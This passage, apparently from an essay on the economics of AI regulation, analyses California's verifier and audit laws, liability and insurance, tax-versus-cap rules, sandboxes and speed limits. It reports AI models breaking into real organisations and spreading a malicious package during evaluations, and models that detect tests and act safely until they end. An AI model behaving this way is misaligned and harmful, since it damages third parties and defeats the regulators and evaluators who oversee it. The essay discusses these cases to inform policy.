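The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) attributes the bill to Fathom. An earlier version would have protected developers from tort suits if they met a private body's standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill still included a state commission on AI safety standards as late as June 2026. The final law has neither the tort protection nor the commission. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

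Developers may see little reason to pay for private audits. In the earlier example, certification cost 3 and full protection was worth 5. If a favourable audit lowers expected damages by only a fifth, it is worth 1, and the developer won't buy one unless customers or insurers ask for it.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) only partly addresses the conflict of interest. A designated verifier may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but payment may not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying for a favorable result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year.

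The state must also write procedures for suspending verifiers for incompetence, misrepresentation or conflicts of interest. If it suspended verifiers that missed serious dangers, the effect would be something like the repayment rule, except that verifiers would risk losing their designation instead of a fee. But the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a verifier's tests, so the state may learn that a verifier missed a danger only after an accident.

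AB 1405 regulates auditors in more detail. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months. Auditors must describe any gaps in their access in their reports and keep their evidence for ten years, which would help anyone who later checked it. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

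Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for a year after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer can apply the day after finishing. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't in itself count as a conflict of interest.

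MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California while federal legislation is stalled. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would override some state laws, would go further than California. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Illinois' compulsory audits and the White House accord also let developers choose their auditors.

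Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, where the evaluators could see more than any of these auditors. Someone who is present during training may notice a problem that someone who examines only the finished model would miss. But the promises are voluntary, so a company that dislikes what its evaluators find can end the arrangement. Evaluators who want to stay have a reason to be agreeable, and those who share an office with the staff for months may come to adopt their views.

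An embedded evaluator would be more independent if a public body chose and paid it, and if it could report dangers directly to the regulator. Developers would probably resist, since the evaluator would know their trade secrets. A duty of confidentiality with an exception for dangers to the public might persuade some of them.

### Critics and supporters

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which LawAI republished, argues that private verification schemes share a basic flaw because developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers who certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake.

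Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing insured harm of 100. A verifier that wrongly passes it may lose a client or a licence, but an insurer that wrongly calls it safe loses 10 on average. That gives the insurer a better reason to look closely. This advantage shrinks for catastrophes too large to insure and disappears where insurers exclude AI. Insurers would also need technical experts to inspect developers, so they could hire the licensed verifiers that CSIS recommends.

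Supporters of verification reply that it is still a large improvement on letting developers judge themselves. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that in its model one company builds the system, another tests it, and the government sets the standard. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of Fathom's founders compares verification to a crash test of the product itself, as distinct from an audit of whether a company kept its promises. Testing the product addresses a weakness in laws that let developers write their own frameworks, since a verifier could fail a dangerous model even if its developer had promised very little.

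The comparison doesn't answer the objection about who pays, though, since car insurers fund the best-known American crash tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act cites aircraft, drugs and company accounts as cases where the firm doesn't have the final say. A public agency approves drugs, but companies hire the auditors who check their accounts, and that arrangement has produced some famous failures.

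Supporters could accept the criticism without giving up on private verifiers. A law could let developers pay for verification through a levy while the regulator assigned the work, as in Gujarat. None of the schemes adopted in 2026 does this.

### Who has to contain a test?

Outside testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external cyber evaluations.

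OpenAI was running the test itself when its agents attacked Hugging Face that month. When a developer lends its model to an outside tester, each may rely on the other to contain it. The tester usually builds the test environment and can check whether it connects to the internet. The developer knows more about what the model can do and, if the model runs on its servers, can watch it and shut it off.

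Suppose an escape would cause harm of 50, and a thorough check of the test environment costs 1 and cuts the chance of an escape from 4% to 1%. The check is worth doing because it saves the public 1.5 on average. But a small testing firm with assets of 5 is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the full harm. The check saves the firm only 0.15 on average, so the firm skips it.

A developer that had to pay for all the harm would save 1.5, so it would pay the tester to do the check and ask for proof. This is a good reason to make the developer liable to victims, while giving the tester its own duty to secure the environment. The developer should also have to monitor the model during the test, since either party could make a mistake.

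California's new laws leave this question open. SB 813 requires the state to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to suspend a verifier, but it doesn't specify how to isolate a test or who pays if a model escapes. AB 1405 covers audits of a company's controls but not model containment. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, so it presumably wouldn't cover a model that escaped a test on its own.

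Full liability could discourage developers from allowing outside tests. In the example, even a properly contained test costs the developer 1.5, counting the check and the remaining risk. A developer that gains only 1 from the test will refuse it if it is voluntary. A regulator that wants both outside testing and careful containment may therefore have to make the tests compulsory or pay part of the cost.

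## What rule is best when nobody knows how large the risk is?

Many of the rules so far depend on figures that nobody has for frontier AI, such as a 1% chance of a disaster or an average harm of 5. Three different gaps in knowledge can lie behind a missing figure:

- The developers know what it costs them to reduce a risk, but the regulator doesn't.
- Nobody knows how much harm a model will do.
- Developers and the regulator have each estimated the harm, and they disagree.

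The best rule depends on which of these gaps matters most.

### A tax or a fixed limit?

Suppose developers save money by running AI agents without human supervision, but this lack of supervision puts the public at risk. The regulator can tax each unit of unsupervised work or limit the total. If the regulator knew the developers' costs, the tax and the limit could give the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know those costs.

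Let *q* be the number of units that developers give up. Giving up one more unit is worth 50 − 4*q* to the public (the marginal benefit) and costs the developers *q* + *θ* (the marginal cost). Only the developers know *θ*, but the regulator knows that *θ* has a mean of zero and a variance of 2. This example assumes that *θ* is either +1.41 or −1.41, with equal probability.

On average, benefit and cost both equal 10 at *q* = 10. The regulator can therefore order developers to give up 10 units, or charge them a tax of 10 on each unit they keep. Under the tax, they give up units until the next one would cost more than 10, which happens at *q* = 10 − *θ*.

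| Developers' costs | Rule | Units given up | Public's benefit | Developers' cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Limit | 10 | 300 | 64.1 | 235.9 |
| High | Tax | 8.59 | 281.9 | 49 | 232.9 |
| Low | Limit | 10 | 300 | 35.9 | 264.1 |
| Low | Tax | 11.41 | 310.1 | 49 | 261.1 |

The tax saves developers 1 on average, because they do less safety work when it is expensive and more when it is cheap. But this variation makes the public worse off by 4 on average, so the limit is better by 3.

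The same reasoning gives the general formula. Let *c* be the slope of the marginal cost (1 in the example), *b* the slope of the marginal benefit (−4) and *σ*² the variance of *θ* (2). A tax moves *q* away from the planned level by *θ*/*c*. That saves developers *σ*²/(2*c*) on average and changes the public's benefit by *bσ*²/(2*c*²), which is a loss because *b* is negative. Adding the two gives

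advantage of the tax = *σ*²(*b* + *c*)/(2*c*²) = 2 × (−4 + 1)/2 = −3.

The limit is therefore better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, as Guerreiro and colleagues put it in a 2025 draft paper. If marginal benefits had a slope of −0.5 instead of −4, the tax would be better by 0.5. More uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but doesn't change which rule is better.

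A regulator that knows the whole benefit curve can do better than both rules by raising the charge as unsupervised work increases. Developers would then give up 9.72 or 10.28 units, the best result in each case.

### Which slopes fit catastrophic AI risk?

Weitzman's formula depends on how quickly the harm from one more unit of activity changes as the activity grows, not on the size of the harm. AI risks could follow at least three patterns.

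Some harms add up steadily. If each extra million hours of unsupervised work leads to about the same amount of fraud, the marginal benefit is flat and a tax is better. A catastrophe can follow this pattern too if every training run adds the same small chance of one. The tax would then have to be very high, and developers would have to be able to pay it.

Other harms may rise sharply past a threshold. For example, defenders might cope with a thousand rogue agents but not ten thousand. The marginal benefit is steep near such a threshold, and a limit is much safer than a tax because a small mistake in setting the tax could push developers past the threshold.

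In a third pattern, most of the harm comes from the first failure. Once one model has published a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, a second model that does the same adds little harm. Halving the number of such models may achieve almost nothing, so the choice is between a ban and no rule. Weitzman's formula doesn't apply because it assumes that the best amount lies between the two.

How steeply the cost of reducing risk rises is also uncertain. If developers can reduce risk by buying more computing power, each further step costs about the same, and a limit is better. If they need more of a few scarce experts, each step costs much more than the last, which favours a tax.

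Not knowing the harm doesn't in itself favour either rule, since developers can't respond to a fact that nobody knows. The uncertainty does matter if costs and harm rise together. This seems likely for AI, because a more capable model can do more damage and its developer loses more by holding it back. Under a tax, developers would then hold back least when the danger is greatest. Weitzman's formula allows for this by subtracting the covariance of costs and benefits, divided by *c*, from the tax's advantage. A covariance of 1 changes that advantage from 0.5 to −0.5.

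For catastrophic risks, limits look better than a tax because there may be a threshold, danger is linked to capability, and no developer could pay a tax that matched the harm. But these are judgments, and anyone who applies the formula to frontier AI today has to guess the numbers.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the harm

Even leading researchers disagree about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about them, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who proposed the two-stage rule with a sandbox, argue in the May 2026 version of their paper that taxes fail because of this kind of honest disagreement.

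A tax equal to the harm a model causes may not stop a release that the regulator considers too risky. Suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and might cause harm of 100. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, and the developer thinks it is 2%. The developer expects to pay 2 and releases the model, though by the regulator's estimate society loses 10 on average. Multiplying the tax by ten would stop this developer but would be far too much for one that shared the regulator's view. A developer that is certain its model is safe would ignore the tax, however large the multiple.

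The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. It would charge 20, and the developer wouldn't release the model. This settles the release decision, but it gives developers the wrong incentives when they decide how large a test to run beforehand.

Suppose a developer can first release a product to a limited number of users. The chance that this test reveals whether the product is safe grows with the square root of the number of users, from 50% with 25,000 users to 100% with 100,000. Each thousand users in the test causes an average net loss to society of 1. A product that proves safe is worth 200, and any other product leaves the market.

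The regulator thinks the product has a 50% chance of being safe, so an answer is worth 100 to society. The best test then has 25,000 users, which brings an average gain of 50 − 25 = 25. A developer that pays 1 per thousand users and would collect the 200 chooses a bigger test, because it is more confident of a good result:

| Developer's estimate that the product is safe | Users tested with a charge of 1 per thousand | Users tested with a charge of 1.43 per thousand | Users tested with a cap of 25,000 and no charge |
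|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| 80% | 64,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |

The regulator could get both developers to test on 25,000 users by charging the first 1.2 and the second 1.6, but it would have to know what each believes. If it asked, the second would pretend to be as doubtful as the first. The best single charge is about 1.43, which makes one test too small and the other too large.

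A cap of 25,000 users avoids this difficulty because both developers want to test on at least that many, so both test on exactly that number. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule therefore caps the number of users in the sandbox, unless the regulator's own estimate of the harm is low enough to allow an immediate full release. The regulator then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the product.

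There is a proof that this rule reaches the social optimum even if the regulator doesn't know what any developer believes, and that a fixed tax per user generally doesn't. The rule also works when developers can't pay more than they earn from the product, whereas a tax on realised harm fails in that case even if everyone agrees about the risk.

The cap's advantage over a single charge grows as developers' opinions about the risk differ more. In the example, the best single charge brings society an average gain of 24.5, which is 2% less than the cap brings. If one developer put the chance of safety at 50% and the other at 100%, the best single charge would bring 10% less than the cap.

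### What the two-stage rule assumes

The rule depends on being able to reverse a release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a product does no further harm once the regulator withdraws it. If nobody can undo a release, test results come too late to be useful. The regulator should then skip the test and allow the product only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

The regulator also has to know, among other things, what the product is worth to users and how quickly a test reveals harm. The test results must be public. The cap also requires that no developer be more pessimistic than the regulator, because it can't make a worried developer run a larger test than it wants. A regulator that expected such developers could add a minimum test size.

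The model assumes, more debatably, that the regulator's estimate of the harm is right. Its "social optimum" is the best outcome by that estimate. If a developer is confident because it knows more than the regulator, the rule ignores useful knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers are much better informed, disagreement is small and the charges are enforceable.

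Sandboxes already exist in finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015 and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German regulators use similar schemes for self-driving cars, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Firms generally apply to join these schemes, so the overconfident developers that Guerreiro and colleagues would most want to test can stay out.

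### A cap for when nobody knows what developers will learn

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops the two-stage rule's assumption that the regulator knows how informative a test will be. In its model, a developer scales up a technology and privately learns whether it is dangerous. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. It therefore looks for the rule with the best guarantee, meaning the highest average result if the developer learns in whatever way is worst for the public.

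The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard cap on scale, with no further tax on increases in scale below the cap.

Suppose that each unit of scale earns the developer 1 if the technology is safe and costs it 1 if it is dangerous. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but a dangerous technology also does extra harm of 0.05 times the square of its scale. Everyone starts out 60% sure that it is safe:

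| Scale | Developer's average gain | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −180 |

Without a rule, the developer scales up as far as it can. A tax of 0.3 per unit would stop it, because it expects to earn only 0.2 per unit. But if mildly good news then makes it 66% sure of safety, it expects 0.32 per unit, pays the tax and scales up to 100. The public loses 138 on average, and the tax raises only 30. At a scale of 1,000, the average loss would be almost 17,000.

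Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a developer learns in nearly the worst way when each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to take another, while the public, with more to lose, would prefer it to stop. This is a natural way to learn about rare disasters, since a long time passes without one whether or not the technology is safe.

In the example, the best rule is a cap of 10 and a fee of 2. The fee equals what the developer expects to gain at the cap if it learns nothing. Information can only improve its prospects, so it always agrees to take part. The public's average result, including the fee, is never below 2. (A regulator that gave no weight to the revenue would set the cap at 5.)

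The rule adds no further tax below the cap because a tax on each step could make a developer stop just to save money, even when another step would be good for everyone. Without such a tax, a developer that stops early must have had bad news, and news bad enough to stop the developer would make the more cautious regulator want to stop too.

The cap that provides this guarantee also stops a developer that has good reason to go on. If the developer became certain that the technology was safe, both sides would gain from a scale of 100, but the developer would still have to stop at 10. The regulator can't make an exception for developers that claim to be certain, because the others would make the same claim. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose letting the cap rise or fall as the regulator itself learns more, so a regulator with more expertise can set a looser rule.

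### Speed limits

Developers may also learn by waiting, for instance when a side effect takes months to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add this to their model and find that the best guarantee comes from a limit on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator sets each period's limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

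Take the same technology, and suppose that half of all dangerous technologies are revealed as dangerous within a year. A regulator that looked only one year ahead would set the first cap at 5. If nothing went wrong, it would become 75% sure of safety and raise the cap to 20. If its confidence fell to 50%, it would allow no more growth.

The limit gives the best guarantee even if the regulator doesn't know exactly how far the developer's interests differ from the public's, as long as the developer is the less cautious of the two. A developer may stay below the limit because of something it has learned privately or wants to wait for, and the public also gains from that delay.

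Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can grow only in distinct steps, this is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator will never want to abandon halfway. The regulator doesn't have to promise anything in advance, because at each stage it would choose the same limit anyway.

However, the regulator needs something to measure. A limit on computing power becomes less strict as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of it. A limit on the number of users does not address dangers that arise inside the company.

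### Is it better to wait or to learn from use?

A 2023 open letter called for developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Whether such a delay helps depends on how people learn about the technology's harm and whether they can undo its spread.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* for adopting transformative technologies slowly. In their model, a new technology can spread through many sectors of the economy, and a disaster may later reveal that it is harmful. Some sectors then can't stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that come to rely on chatbots. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe, no matter how widely society uses it.

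Suppose AI would give banks and schools a benefit of 2 each per year, but if they were stuck with it after a disaster, banks would lose 50 and schools 500. The chance that AI is dangerous is 20%. If it is, a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, and half of the sectors that use AI will be stuck with it. The risk of being stuck is therefore 1% a year, which gives an expected annual loss of 0.5 for banks and 5 for schools. Since the annual benefit is 2, banks should adopt AI now, while schools should wait until the chance that AI is dangerous has dropped to 8%, which takes almost 11 years without a disaster.

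Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by sector or, if such taxes aren't possible, temporary bans in the sectors with the most to lose. They also find that society should usually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because the harm it can do grows with its abilities and a short delay gives up only a small part of a very large future benefit.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, often reaches the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

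Suppose a technology brings 1 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing harm of 3 a year. Next year's results count for 0.9 of this year's, and a year of full use, or of waiting where that works, settles the question. The value of each choice over two years is:

| How people learn | Can they stop using it? | Adopt fully now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 0.34 | 0 |
| Only through use | No | −0.38 | 0 |
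| With time alone | Yes | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| With time alone | No | −0.38 | 0.54 |

In the first row, adoption is worthwhile even though the technology is expected to do more harm than good in its first year. With these numbers, adoption remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 49%. When people can't stop using the technology, partial adoption may be best. If the chance of harm were 30%, society should start with about 59% of full use and expand if nothing went wrong.

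Both kinds of learning matter for AI. Laboratories can test whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but they can't easily find out how criminals will use the model or how it will affect schools. A limited release is most useful for finding dangers that appear only in use and that a small number of users can reveal. In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) also urges governments to make AI adoption easier to reverse, which would make more limited releases worthwhile.

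Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month. The attack is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a period without a disaster, though it doesn't settle whether a pause in 2023 would have helped.

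### When the test itself does the damage

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm from a test is proportional to the number of users, which isn't true of some AI risks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests when no member of the public was using them. In the earlier example, the best test brought an average gain of 25. If any test, however small, also had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that did 5,000 of harm, even the best test would lose society 25 on average, so the regulator shouldn't allow any.

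A rule that begins at release also comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's caps can apply to development itself and are designed on the assumption that its steps cannot be undone. They therefore suit irreversible dangers better than a sandbox does, provided that the regulator can see what happens inside the company.

### Models that behave differently in tests

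A test can also mislead the regulator because some models can detect that they are being tested, and a dangerous one might act safely until the test is over. A larger test would reduce random error but may not solve this problem.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and releasing it is worth 200 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, the regulator can be 91% sure that a model with a clean result is safe, and releasing it is worth about 155 on average. But if dangerous models behave well in most tests, so that the test catches only 20% of them, the regulator should be just 56% sure, and release is worth −22 on average. A regulator that wrongly believes the test catches 90% will confidently approve the model anyway.

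Speed limits have the same weakness if the regulator raises them after each clean result. But they still keep the first mistakes small and give officials more time to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Can the regulator still say no?

The two-stage rule doesn't require the regulator to make promises. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the regulator does whatever is best at each stage, so it withdraws a product only when it wants to. But their model leaves out the disruption withdrawal causes, which may be too great once hospitals rely on a product. A developer that foresees this has a reason to make its test users as dependent on the product as it can.

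Keeping the test small and short makes a product easier to withdraw, as does requiring users to keep their old systems running until the regulator decides. A speed limit is easier to enforce because the regulator only has to refuse the next increase and never has to take a product away from anyone. Even refusing may be difficult when a rival or another country is moving ahead, and none of these models includes the resulting political pressure.

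### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing, the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos to selected firms, gave defenders a head start in repairing software. Guerreiro and colleagues also see it as an example of the limited test in their theory. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often doubted that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

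In their model, a developer limits its release voluntarily only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself to make a full release unattractive. Anthropic may fear lawsuits or damage to its reputation, or may simply care about the consequences. A developer that worried less would release its model to everyone at once, so Project Glasswing is weak evidence of how other companies would behave without a rule.

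The project can show how well the model finds flaws and how fast firms repair them, but it can't show much about what criminals would do with the model, because Anthropic was trying to keep them out. Anthropic can end a firm's access because it hasn't published the model's weights, but nobody can make people forget a flaw the model has already found.

Under the two-stage rule, a regulator would have decided how many firms could take part and whether a wider release should follow. Anthropic made the first decision itself, and no American regulator had the power to make the second. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer and a regulator agree about release when the test shows very little harm or a great deal. They disagree when the harm is moderate and falls mostly on outsiders. In that case, a developer that decides for itself releases the product.
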